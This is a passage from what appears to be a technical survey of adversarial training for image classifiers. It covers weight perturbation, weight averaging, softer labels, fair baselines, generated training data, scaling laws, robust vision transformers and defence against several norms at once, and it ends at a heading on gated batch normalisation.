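Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) takes about 8% more time than PGD training. On CIFAR-100, it raised the best accuracy under 20-step PGD from 27.2% to 30.7% and the final accuracy from 20.8% to 30.3%. The larger gain in final accuracy agrees with the conclusion of *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) that AWP works mainly by suppressing robust overfitting. Random weight changes, by contrast, had almost no effect up to γ = 0.3, and from 0.6 they made the network harder to train.

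Under AutoAttack, AWP raised a wide network's CIFAR-10 accuracy from 52.60% to 54.04% with PGD training and from 53.08% to 56.17% with TRADES.

A flat surface alone doesn't ensure high test robustness. In the same experiments, the early-stopped network had the flattest surface but not the highest test robustness, because it had learned less from the training images. Setting γ to 0.02 also gave a very flat surface but lower robust accuracy.

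### Weight averaging with data augmentation

Several of the methods above test a running average of the weights, θ′, instead of the current weights θ. The trainer updates the average after every training step:

θ′ ← τθ′ + (1 − τ)θ

The weight average mostly reflects the last 1/(1 − τ) updates, where τ is the decay rate. Rebuffi and colleagues set τ to 0.999, so their average covers about 1,000 updates, or ten epochs at their batch size. Once the network has been overfitting for longer than that, the average contains mostly overfitted weights, and the averaged network becomes less robust too.

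Rebuffi and colleagues guessed that averaging successive versions of a network works best when, as in a good ensemble, the versions are equally accurate but make different mistakes. Data augmentation, which alters the training images, could keep them equally accurate by slowing the decline from overfitting. They tested several kinds. Without averaging, mixup had a lower best score than random cropping, but its score did not decline. With averaging, it scored higher than random cropping. Cutout still overfitted and gained less from averaging. CutMix, which replaces part of one image with a piece of another, did not overfit and gained the most. With averaging, it scored 3.06 points higher than random cropping under a combination of AutoAttack's strongest parts and another attack, compared with a gain of 0.91 for mixup.

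Their best CIFAR-10 model without outside data reached 60.07% robust accuracy, compared with 57.20% for the earlier model they built on. This qualifies Rice and colleagues' finding that augmentation by itself doesn't improve on early stopping, since it does when combined with weight averaging.

Training can also continue from the averaged weights. *Adversarial Training with Stochastic Weight Average* (2020) regularly replaces the current weights with averaged ones, while Pan does this only when held-out accuracy falls sharply. In 2026, four of Pan's single-step runs averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack, close to the 50.49% from multi-step PGD training with weight averaging.

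### Softer labels

In adversarial training, an attacked image keeps its original label even if the perturbation has made another class more plausible. *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021) treats this mismatch as a kind of label noise, which the network eventually memorises. If this is right, training with less certain labels should reduce robust overfitting.

Label smoothing moves a fixed share of the target probability from the correct class to the others. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, found that a share of 0.2 raised AutoAttack accuracy from 48.51% to 49.20% on a ResNet-18 and from 52.19% to 53.00% on a wide network. Increasing the share to 0.4 roughly halved the ResNet-18's gain. They warn that smoothing can mask gradients, so a gain under PGD alone is weak evidence of robustness.

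Distillation uses the output of another network, the teacher, as part of the target:

target = (1 − λ) × original label + λ × teacher's probabilities

Unlike smoothing, this gives an ambiguous image a less certain label than a clear one. Chen and colleagues (2021) combined a robust teacher, an ordinarily trained teacher and weight averaging, and considered all three necessary. *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* reports that the robust teacher alone is enough if its settings are right. The full combination didn't reliably prevent overfitting when the settings for the averaging, such as its starting epoch or decay rate, were poorly chosen.

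### S2O and the limits of a smaller gap

*S2O* (Jin, Yi and colleagues, 2026) starts from a theoretical bound under which robust error on new data is, with high probability, at most the robust training error plus a term that depends on the weights. Earlier versions of the bound assumed that random disturbances to different weights are independent. *S2O* allows them to be correlated and argues that lower correlation tightens the bound.

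Measuring every correlation would take far too much memory, so they estimate them from the activations that enter the last layer. They average the products of all pairs of activations, invert the resulting matrix, and rescale it so that its diagonal entries are 1. The penalty is α times the sum of the squared entries, computed once for clean images and once for attacked ones. Since the diagonal is fixed, training can lower the penalty only by shrinking the other entries. S2O adds about 20% to training time. On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the results were:

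| α | PGD, training images | PGD, test images | AutoAttack, test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.33% | 52.77% | 47.1% |
| 0.05 | 61.99% | 53.82% | 48.5% |
| 0.1 | 61.50% | 55.11% | 48.3% |
| 0.3 | 59.36% | 54.24% | 46.5% |

The gap is smallest at α = 0.3, at 5.1 points, but AutoAttack accuracy there is lower than with plain PGD training. The gap shrank partly because the network did worse on the training images. At α = 0.1, the gain measured with PGD is about twice the gain measured with AutoAttack. When Jin and colleagues added S2O to TRADES with AWP on a wide network, PGD accuracy rose by 1.5 points, but AutoAttack accuracy fell from 56.2% to 55.9%. With generated training images, S2O raised AutoAttack accuracy from 61.0% to 61.4%. The gain was larger on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, where one vision transformer (an image network without convolutional layers) went from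 60.2% to 63.6%. S2O looks like a modest improvement that depends on α.

### Basic settings can outweigh a new method

Pang and colleagues listed the training settings of 21 adversarial training methods on CIFAR-10. Training lasted between 30 and 300 epochs, initial learning rates went up to 0.3, and there were three different values of weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each update. Weight decay turned out to matter a great deal. On a wide network with PGD training, raising it from 0.0001 to 0.0005 increased AutoAttack accuracy from 46.43% to 52.19%, while clean accuracy hardly changed. With the lower value, the network learned faster but overfitted sooner. (Rice and colleagues found little benefit from stronger weight penalties, but they started their search at 0.0005.)

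Their results for TRADES and PGD training on the same architecture show how this can distort a comparison:

| Weight decay | PGD training, AutoAttack | TRADES, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 48.72% | 50.94% |
| 0.0005 | 52.19% | 53.83% |

With equal weight decay, TRADES leads by 1.6 to 2.2 points. Giving TRADES the higher value and PGD training the lower one would widen the lead to 5.1 points, and the opposite choice would put PGD training ahead. Using Adam instead of gradient descent with momentum also lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy under AutoAttack by 4.5 points, and quadrupling the batch size without changing the learning rate lowered a wide network's accuracy under PGD by 6.4 points. Pang and colleagues caution that the best values may differ on other datasets.

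Differences in weight decay affect some of the gains reported above. The 53.08% baseline for AWP is the leaderboard score of the original TRADES model, which used a weight decay of 0.0002, while the AWP model used 0.0005. AWP's lead shrinks from 3.1 points to about 2.3 when the baseline is Pang and colleagues' retrained TRADES.

A fair comparison therefore needs a baseline with the same architecture, data, schedule, weight decay and batch size, tuned with as much effort as the new method. The rule for choosing checkpoints must also be the same. *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) follows good practice by reporting both the best and the final epoch, but its learning rate first drops at epoch 100 of 110. Its final networks have therefore had ten epochs to overfit, compared with a hundred in Rice and colleagues' runs, so the two sets of final scores aren't comparable.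 All of a model's scores should also come from one checkpoint, because the best checkpoints for clean and robust accuracy often differ, as *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023) notes. The AWP paper's main comparison takes the best checkpoint separately for each attack, so a row of its results may not describe any single network.

### Choosing a checkpoint without the test set

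Picking the checkpoint with the best test score leaks information from the test set, and it's unnecessary. Rice and colleagues used 1,000 held-out training images to pick the checkpoint and lost only 0.2 points compared with the best choice on the test set. The following procedure extends their method.

1. Hold out about 1,000 training images and track PGD accuracy on them after every epoch, as when monitoring single-step training. Take equal numbers from each class, and keep these images out of the training of any teacher network too.
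2. Keep the PGD settings the same throughout. Ten steps are enough for a rough curve, while Rebuffi and colleagues used 40 to choose checkpoints. If the run uses weight averaging, test the averaged weights as well.
3. Save each new best checkpoint, and continue well past the first drop in the learning rate, since the best one usually comes after it.
4. Treat differences of a point or two as ties, since the held-out set is small. Run AutoAttack on the held-out images for the few best checkpoints and keep the winner.
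5. Use the same held-out images to choose weight decay, γ, α and any other setting. After many such choices the held-out score becomes too optimistic, so don't report it as the result.
6. Run AutoAttack on the test set once, for the chosen checkpoint, and report its clean accuracy alongside. Report the final checkpoint's scores too, but don't switch to it if they turn out higher.

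## Adding data, model size and compute

When trained on only CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, the best models described so far reach about 60% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. Models that score higher also used extra images, and usually a larger network and a longer training run.

### Pseudo-labels for unlabeled images

Images are easy to collect, but labeling them takes people's time. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) argue that most of the extra images don't need human labels. Robustness mainly requires a network to keep its prediction the same throughout the ball around an image, and a trainer can check that without knowing the correct label. They first train a classifier on the labeled images in the ordinary way. This classifier is accurate but not robust, and its predictions serve as pseudo-labels for the remaining images.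 They then train the final network on both sets of images with the TRADES loss. Raghunathan and colleagues later analyzed this method, which is called robust self-training.

"Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness" added 500,000 images to the CIFAR-10 training set, using a classifier to select them from 80 Million Tiny Images, the larger collection that CIFAR-10 comes from. The final network had 62.5% accuracy under the strongest attack in the paper, compared with 55.4% for the original TRADES model. A later evaluation with AutoAttack lowered the 62.5% figure to 59.53%. With ordinary training, the final network's robust accuracy was 0%, so the extra images help only if the network is trained on attacked versions of them.

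Wrong pseudo-labels do little harm. The house-number dataset SVHN has 73,000 main training images and 531,000 extra ones. Carmon and colleagues removed the labels from the extra images and still gained 4 to 10 points of robust accuracy. Restoring the true labels added at most one more point. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019), which appeared at about the same time, reports a similar result on CIFAR-10. Starting from 4,000 labeled images, adding unlabeled images gave over 95% of the improvement from adding the same number of labeled ones.

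Carmon and colleagues also prove that unlabeled examples are enough in Schmidt and colleagues' two-class problem, where robust classification needs far more examples than ordinary classification. The learner multiplies each input by its label and averages the results. Correct pseudo-labels add to the signal and wrong ones subtract from it, so some signal remains if enough of them are correct. The noise shrinks as the number of examples grows. Irrelevant examples make this much less efficient. If only half of the unlabeled examples are relevant, the learner needs twice as many relevant ones, and so four times as many in total.

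### Generated images

The creators of 80 Million Tiny Images later withdrew it because it contained offensive images. By then, models depended heavily on it. The best network in 2020, a WideResNet-70-16, had 65.87% robust accuracy with outside images and 57.14% without them. Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, set out to close this gap with images from a generative model that had itself seen only the CIFAR-10 training set. An ordinary classifier, also trained on that set, provides the pseudo-labels. The robust network then minimises

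α × (average adversarial loss on original images) + (1 − α) × (average adversarial loss on generated images)

It is surprising that training on generated images helps, since the generator has no information beyond the same 50,000 images. Gowal and colleagues argue that robust training needs varied images that fill the gaps between the originals, whereas cropping or recolouring an image gives another image very close to it.

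They tested this with a very crude generator. For each class, they fitted a normal distribution to the pixel values of its 5,000 images and drew 100,000 new ones, which were coloured blurs. A mixture of 80% real images and 20% blurs raised robust accuracy by 0.93 points, about as much as weight averaging or TRADES. Mixtures in which fewer than half the images were real did worse than real images alone. In their analysis, a generator is useful if three conditions hold: the classifier labels realistic images correctly, the generator rarely produces images that fool that classifier, and it has some chance of producing any realistic image. The blurs may come close enough to meeting these conditions, but the analysis assumes a network of unlimited capacity, so image quality still matters for real networks.

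Of four modern generators, a diffusion model covered the real images best. With 100 million of its images, a WideResNet-70-16 reached 66.10%, nine points more than without them. With the same images, a WideResNet-28-10 reached 63.38% and the small PreActResNet-18 reached 58.50%, which is still higher than the WideResNet-70-16 reached without generated images.

Wang and colleagues' *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) then replaced the generator with the newer elucidating diffusion model (EDM). With half as many generated images and the same architecture, batch size and number of epochs, robust accuracy rose from 66.10% to 70.69% and clean accuracy from 88.74% to 93.25%. Some other settings differed, but the comparison suggests that better images account for most of the gain.

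### The CIFAR-10 record

Three later papers raised the score further. *Robust Principles* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) changed the architecture but used the same images as Wang and colleagues. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) used more and better images and a larger network. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) replaced the convolutional network with a transformer.

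| Model | Network | Weights | Extra images | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon and colleagues | WideResNet-28-10 | 36 million | 500,000 real, pseudo-labeled | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| Gowal and colleagues | WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | 100 million generated | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| Wang and colleagues | WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | 50 million generated | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| *Robust Principles* | Modified WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | 50 million generated | 93.27% | 71.07% |
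| Bartoldson and colleagues | WideResNet-94-16 | 366 million | 300 million generated | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Wu, Song and colleagues | ViT-L/2 | 302 million | 50 million generated | 95.76% | 74.97% |

The 66.10% was a record only among models trained without outside data, because a model from Rebuffi and colleagues had already reached 66.56% with extra real images. In April 2026, the top CIFAR-10 score on RobustBench was still 73.71%, and the transformer was not listed. RobustBench also listed a modified version of Bartoldson and colleagues' model, which scored 75.28% under AutoAttack but 73.10% under a stronger attack.

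Scores on CIFAR-100 are much lower. In April 2026, Wang and colleagues' model ranked first on RobustBench for that dataset, with 42.67% accuracy under AutoAttack. Wu, Song and colleagues report 44.07%.

### A scaling law for adversarial training

Bartoldson and colleagues tested whether adding data, model size and compute would eventually solve adversarial robustness on CIFAR-10. Their 238 training runs used more than 10²² arithmetic operations in total. For the scaling law, they trained eight WideResNets, with 6 to 316 million weights, on 5 to 100 million generated images, using nearly every image only once per network. They also varied image quality by changing the generator or the number of steps it took. They measured quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares statistics of generated and real images and is zero for a perfect match. The FID ranged from 35.54 to 1.65.

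They then fitted a formula for the loss on attacked test images. Let N be the number of weights, D the number of training images and F the FID. With their fitted constants filled in, the formula is

loss = 6.69 / N^0.24 + 9.89 × (1 + F)^(−0.28) / D^0.23 + 0.48 × (1 + F)^0.16

The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the dataset grows. The third term is a floor that depends only on the quality of the images. A straight line converts the loss into accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack:

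accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × loss

For a network with 267 million weights and 100 million images from the best generator, the three terms are 0.06, 0.11 and 0.56. They add up to 0.73, which gives an accuracy of about 71%. Doubling the number of images would raise accuracy by 1.2 points, compared with 0.7 for doubling the size of the network. Either change takes about twice the computation, so adding images is the better use of computation.

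The best split of a fixed budget follows from the same formula. Training takes about 7,822 × N × D operations, and minimising the loss under that constraint gives

best N ∝ budget^0.48 and best D ∝ budget^0.52

If the generated images are good, a hundred times more compute calls for a network about nine times larger and a dataset about eleven times larger. With images from the worst generator, a simpler fit gave exponents of 0.73 for network size and 0.27 for dataset size, because adding more poor images helps little.

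By this standard, Wang and colleagues' network was too large for its data. Bartoldson and colleagues tested the prediction by training a WideResNet-82-8, with 79 million weights, using the same amount of computation. It reached 71.59% under AutoAttack, nearly a percentage point more than the record model, which had over three times as many weights. Their 73.71% model used more computation and trained on 500 million generated images, 300 million of them distinct, plus one original CIFAR-10 image for every seven generated ones. Another model, trained only on generated images, still reached 71.7%.

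As N and D grow without limit, the formula's first two terms vanish and only the floor is left, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 84% with the best generator and about 90% with perfect images. Even with perfect images, matching human performance would take an estimated 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading graphics processors of 2024.

The plateau is a long extrapolation, since the best model is 16 points below it. A second formula, which better fits the runs that used poor images, has a floor of 0.52 instead of 0.48, which the same straight line converts to a plateau of 87%. All the runs used WideResNets and one training recipe, so another architecture or loss could have a different limit. The advice on how to split a budget is better supported, because new models that followed it beat the old record.

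### Attacked images that people misjudge

Robust accuracy may have a limit below 100% because some attacked images no longer show what their label says. AutoAttack fooled the model with 73.71% robust accuracy on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 labeled the attacked versions of these images, and the three people also labeled the clean versions.

Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four labelers classified it correctly, or one did with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of those, the network and most labelers gave the same wrong answer. The rest were too ambiguous to show any object clearly.

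If people would have labeled the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%. This is very close to the predicted plateau, but the agreement may be partly luck, because only three people took part and the attack targeted the network rather than people. Their accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images than on the clean versions, which implies they misread at least a tenth of the clean ones. Nearly three points of the shortfall from 100% would therefore exist without any attack.

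Invalid images account for only part of the network's errors. Removing them raises the network's accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and estimated human accuracy to 96.46%, which leaves a gap of about 17 points.

The result also matters for choosing the radius. Tramèr and colleagues had shown that large perturbations can change what people see in a digit, and suspected that the same would happen with photographs at larger radii. Here it happens at the standard radius of 8/255, on about 7% of the test images. Attacks used in training can also change what people see. In one example, ten-step PGD altered a horse so that it could pass for a dog, while the training label was still "horse".

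Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested whether robust networks categorize images as people do, which shared mistakes might suggest. Using four robust ImageNet models, they searched the inputs of an image generator for pictures that two models confidently put in different classes. Sixty people then chose between the two classes, with ten judging each of 1,008 pictures.

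Four models were compared in pairs, using pictures made so that the two models in a pair would classify them differently. Each model agreed with people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority choice of the other participants predicted a person's answer 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The models' average had to be 50%, because every answer matches exactly one model of the pair. But none of the four scored near the 86% expected of a model that categorised pictures as people do, which would also have left the other three well below 50%.

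The stronger evidence comes from 17 other robust models that weren't used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. More robust models didn't agree with people noticeably more often. Because these pictures lie outside the small balls around real photographs, the results show that training inside those balls does little to determine a model's predictions elsewhere, not that l_p robustness failed.

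### Vision transformers on small images

A vision transformer (ViT) cuts an image into patches and lets every patch exchange information with every other. Convolutional layers, by contrast, combine neighbouring pixels. Transformers usually need more data, and earlier attempts to train robust ones on CIFAR-10 had fallen well short of WideResNets. Wu, Song and colleagues trained theirs on Wang and colleagues' 50 million generated images, using patches of 2 × 2 pixels and the TRADES loss. ViT-B/2 has 85 million weights and ViT-L/2 has 302 million:

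| Network | Epochs | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16 (Wang and colleagues) | 2,000 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| ViT-B/2 | 2,000 | 94.35% | 71.31% |
| ViT-B/2 | 6,000 | 94.92% | 72.52% |
| ViT-L/2 | 2,000 | 94.75% | 72.17% |
| ViT-L/2 | 10,000 | 95.76% | 74.97% |

After 2,000 epochs of 50,000 images each (original or generated), the larger transformer was 1.5 points ahead of a WideResNet of similar size. Another 8,000 epochs added 2.8 points, so longer training contributed more to the final score than the change of architecture. At the reported speed, the longest run would take about 43 hours on a large cluster of Google's AI chips. It processed as many images as Bartoldson and colleagues' best run, but used only a sixth as many distinct generated images.

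They varied the share of generated images in ViT-B/2's training and measured accuracy under 40-step PGD instead of AutoAttack. Accuracy was 56.85% with only original images, 71.29% when half the images were generated, and highest, at 73.77%, when nine-tenths were. Training on generated images alone gave an accuracy 0.2 points below that peak. Wang and colleagues had found that a share of eight-tenths was best for WideResNets, but the transformer's accuracy differs by only a quarter of a point between eight-tenths and nine-tenths.

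The choice of optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, matters far more for the ViT-B/2 transformer than for WideResNet-28-10. With stochastic gradient descent, ViT-B/2 reached only 75.06% clean accuracy, and Wu, Song and colleagues give no robust score for it. With Lion, a newer optimiser, it reached 94.35% clean and 71.31% robust accuracy. Switching WideResNet-28-10 to Lion raised its robust accuracy by only 0.1 points, so the optimiser doesn't explain the transformer's lead.

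The best TRADES weight, β, was also lower than usual. Robust accuracy was 71.22% at β = 2, 71.31% at β = 3 and 70.69% at β = 6, while clean accuracy fell steadily from 95.21% to 93.07%. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments with a ResNet-18 and no extra data, robust accuracy was still rising at β = 5. Anyone who adds data or changes the network should therefore tune β again, because keeping the old value can lower both clean and robust accuracy.

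### Architecture and training recipe on ImageNet

*Robust Principles* proposes three design principles for making convolutional networks more robust under many training methods. They concern the balance between depth and width, the first layers, and the design of the blocks that follow, for which the paper recommends smooth activation functions. Together they add 1 to 3 points of AutoAttack accuracy on the CIFAR datasets and 4 to 9 on ImageNet. For example, a ResNet-101 went from 39.78% to 46.26% on ImageNet.

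The first layers also matter in Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*. A standard vision transformer begins by cutting the image into separate patches of 16 × 16 pixels. Singh and colleagues replaced this step with a convolutional stem, a few convolutional layers that shrink the image gradually. They also changed the training recipe in stages and measured AutoAttack accuracy at 4/255:

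| Recipe, each adding to the one above | ConvNeXt-T | With conv. stem | ViT-S | With conv. stem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random initial weights, 50 epochs | 37.1% | 37.6% | 31.8% | 34.4% |
| Start from an ordinary trained model | 41.6% | 42.2% | 39.1% | 44.3% |
| Heavy augmentation | 46.5% | 47.5% | 39.2% | 44.0% |
| 300 epochs | 48.6% | 49.5% | 44.0% | 48.1% |

The stem adds 2.6 to 5.2 points to ViT-S but at most one point to ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, possibly because the standard ConvNeXt already uses small patches. The training recipe adds 11 to 14 points to every network in the table, so it is easy to mistake differences in training for differences in architecture. The order of the steps also matters, since heavy augmentation failed when ConvNeXt started from random weights but added about five points when it started from a normally trained model.

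### A billion weights and a billion images

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, trained a vision transformer with about a billion weights on more than a billion images from the web. PGD training at that scale would normally take far too much computation. Their framework, AdvXL, saves most of it by splitting training into two stages:

1. Pre-train for a long time on shrunken images, with a weak attack of one or two PGD steps.
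2. Fine-tune briefly on full-sized images, with three PGD steps.

In tests on a much smaller transformer, ViT-B/16, using 20-step PGD, pre-training on images of 112 × 112 pixels instead of 224 × 224 cut the computation by three-quarters and lowered robust accuracy only from 54.5% to 52.5%. Pre-training with three attack steps instead of one made no difference. Without fine-tuning, however, robust accuracy was 39.3%. Small images and weak attacks are therefore enough for most of the training, provided that the network is then fine-tuned on full-size images with stronger attacks.

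Web images have captions instead of class labels, so AdvXL uses an existing text model with fixed weights to turn each caption into a vector. The image network learns to give each attacked image a vector that is closer to its own caption's vector than to those of the other captions in the batch. AdvXL classifies an image by comparing its vector with the vectors for the class names.

Their results show how network size and data depend on each other:

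| Network | Training data | Images seen in pre-training | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 256 million | 52.5% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet | 256 million | 54.7% |
| ViT-H/14 | ImageNet | 256 million | 54.9% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K added | 256 million | 56.1% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K added | 789 million | 58.3% |
| ViT-H/14 | ImageNet-21K added | 789 million | 60.5% |
| ViT-L/16 | LAION-400M added | 2.56 billion | 62.2% |
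| ViT-H/14 | DataComp-1B added | 5.12 billion | 68.2% |

ImageNet has about 1.3 million images, ImageNet-21K about 13 million, and the last two datasets about 400 million and 1.3 billion. On ImageNet alone, moving from ViT-L to the larger ViT-H gained 0.2 points. With ImageNet-21K and a longer schedule, the same change gained 2.2 points. More varied data also helped on its own, since ViT-L gained 1.4 points from ImageNet-21K without processing more images in total during training. These results agree with Bartoldson and colleagues' advice to increase the network and the data together.

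The largest model, ViT-g/14, reached 83.9% clean accuracy and 71.0% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, where the previous best was 59.6%. The robust accuracy isn't comparable with the CIFAR-10 record, which uses twice the radius. AdvXL's models also did better against norms they had not trained on. Training took about 12 times as much computation as the previous best model. Wang, Li and colleagues estimate that using full-sized images and strong attacks throughout would have taken about 20 times more computation than this.

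### More data without adversarial training

Very large models might also become robust without adversarial training. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compares 36 existing image models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. The attacks are visible changes such as geometric masks, altered colours and artistic styles. None has a norm limit or uses the model's gradients, so the results provide little evidence about robustness to l_p attacks.

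On average, attack success rates were 3.2 points lower for models with ten times as much training data and 13.4 points lower for models with ten times as many weights. Larger models also tend to have larger training sets, and when Zimmerli and colleagues separated the two effects, the benefit of ten times as much data shrank to 0.46 points, while that of ten times as many weights was still 12.5 points. The choice of images seems to matter more than their number. The most robust model, DINOv2-G, was trained on 142 million carefully selected images, while others trained on about 155 times as many were slightly less robust.

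## Training against several norms at once

Most of the models so far were built to resist attacks in one norm, but an attacker is free to use another. In the union threat model, the attacker may pick whichever norm works best on each image, so the set of allowed perturbations is

B = {‖δ‖_1 ≤ ε_1} ∪ {‖δ‖_2 ≤ ε_2} ∪ {‖δ‖_infinity ≤ ε_infinity}

Union accuracy is the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly under every one of the attacks. It can be far below the lowest single-norm score, because different attacks may fool different images. Take ten invented test images, all of which the model gets right when nobody alters them:

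| Attack | Images fooled | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| l_infinity | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 60% |
| l_2 | 1, 5, 6 | 70% |
| l_1 | 1, 7, 8, 9 | 60% |
| Any of the three | 1 to 9 | 10% |

Only image 10 withstands all three attacks. If the l_2 and l_1 attacks had fooled only images among the first four, union accuracy would have been 60%. Networks trained on several norms are much closer to the second case. Tramèr and Boneh found in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* that most images resist either every type of attack or none.

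Some papers define "union" differently. *Generalist++* (2025) uses it to mean the average of the l_infinity and l_2 scores, which would be 65% for the ten images.

### How much robustness carries over

Croce and Hein (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 against l_infinity attacks of radius 8/255. The network had 48.1% accuracy under those attacks and 59.7% under l_2 attacks of radius 0.5, but only 6.3% under l_1 attacks of radius 12. An l_1 attack of that radius can change a dozen values from black to white, whereas the l_infinity training includes no change that large to any single value. Using a better l_infinity model hardly helps, as the strongest CIFAR-10 network of 2020 had 65.6% l_infinity accuracy in their tests but 8.1% l_1 accuracy.

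On ImageNet, the architecture and training recipe can change l_2 and l_1 accuracy without changing l_infinity accuracy much, so a ranking by l_infinity accuracy is a poor guide to accuracy under the other norms. With the basic training recipe of Singh and colleagues, adding a convolutional stem to ConvNeXt-T barely changed its l_infinity accuracy, but raised its l_2 accuracy at radius 2 from 28.9% to 40.2% and its l_1 accuracy at radius 75 from 8.8% to 18.6%. Heavy augmentation improved the l_infinity accuracy of the version without the stem, but lowered its l_2 and l_1 accuracy by about 4 points each.

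Scale improves robustness in all three norms. Wang, Li and colleagues trained AdvXL's largest model only against l_infinity attacks. It has 71.0% accuracy under those attacks, 70.4% under l_2 attacks of radius 2, and 46.7% under l_1 attacks of radius 75. The best earlier l_infinity-trained models had 56.2% under l_2 and 33.8% under l_1, so accuracy improved slightly more in these two norms than in l_infinity. The AdvXL model's union accuracy still can't exceed its l_1 accuracy, which is 24 points below its l_infinity accuracy.

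### The worst attack or the average

Tramèr and Boneh proposed two ways to train on several norms. Both run a separate attack for each norm on every image. The "max" strategy trains on whichever attacked image has the highest loss:

minimise over θ the average of [ the maximum over p of the maximum over ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε_p of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The "max" strategy would solve the inner problem for the union exactly if every attack found its true maximum. The "avg" strategy replaces the maximum over p with a mean, so it trains on the adversarial examples from every attack, but it can trade robustness in one norm for robustness in the others.

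They also proved that, on some problems, no classifier can be robust to attacks in two norms at once. Their example is a problem from Tsipras and colleagues, with a first feature that matches the label with probability P and, say, 10,000 weak features, each with a mean of η = 0.03 times the label. An l_infinity attack of radius 2η defeats a classifier that relies on the weak features but not one that relies on the first. An l_1 attack of radius 2 can flip the first feature, so it defeats a classifier that relies on that feature. It does not defeat one that relies on the weak features, because it hardly changes their sum, which is typically about 300 in size.

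No other way of combining the features avoids this problem. After the l_infinity attack, a +1 example has a first feature that is +1 with probability P and weak features with mean −η. After an l_1 attack that reverses the first feature, a −1 example also has a first feature that is +1 with probability P and weak features with mean −η. The two kinds of input have the same distribution but need different answers, so a classifier's error rates on them add up to at least 100%. The same holds with the classes swapped. Averaged over the two attacks, every classifier is therefore wrong at least half the time, which is no better than always giving the same answer.

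The trade-off between norms is much less extreme on photographs. On CIFAR-10, Tramèr and Boneh's l_infinity specialist had 71.0% accuracy against l_infinity attacks of radius 4/255, and their l_1 specialist had 66.2% against l_1 attacks of radius about 7.8. A single model that matched both could have had up to 66.2% union accuracy, and the "max" model reached 61.1%. It also reached 100% accuracy on the training set, which suggests that the five-point gap is at least partly due to poor generalisation.

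Results on MNIST were worse, with union accuracy of only about 50%. The networks learned filters that output zero until a pixel passes a threshold. Since most MNIST pixels are black, an l_infinity attack of size 0.3 can't activate these filters. An l_1 or l_2 attack can, but PGD fails to find the perturbations that do so because the gradient is zero below the threshold. Training on all three PGD attacks therefore encouraged gradient masking in the l_1 and l_2 norms, which was revealed by attacks that don't use gradients.

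### Multi steepest descent

Running three separate attacks has another drawback, which is that none of them can use the room that the other balls provide. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, merged them into one attack, multi steepest descent:

1. Start from a perturbation of zero.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current perturbed image.
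3. For each norm, take that norm's best step from the current point, with its own step size, and project the result onto that norm's ball. This gives three candidates.
4. Compute the loss for each candidate and keep the one with the highest.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times, then train on the final perturbation.

The path can switch between norms, and each point on it lies in at least one of the balls. The three candidates share one gradient calculation, so training takes about twice as long as for a single norm, rather than three times as long. The trainer can also correct an imbalance between the norms by changing the step size for each norm.

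Maini and colleagues reported 47.0% union accuracy on CIFAR-10 for multi steepest descent, compared with 40.6% for "avg" and 34.9% for "max". Most of this lead disappeared when Croce and Hein compared the methods again with stronger attacks at almost the same radii, with "max" reaching 44.0% and multi steepest descent 43.9%. The l_1 attack probably explains the change, because the "max" model's l_1 accuracy was 39.4% in the first comparison and 48.6% in the second. If the l_1 attack used in training is weak, "max" training seldom uses its examples.

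The evidence for multi steepest descent is stronger on MNIST, where it had 58.4% union accuracy and "max" had 42.1%. It was also easier to tune. About 40% of the settings that Maini and colleagues tried for it gave more than 50% accuracy, while only 10% of the settings for "max" gave more than 40%.

### Gated batch normalisation

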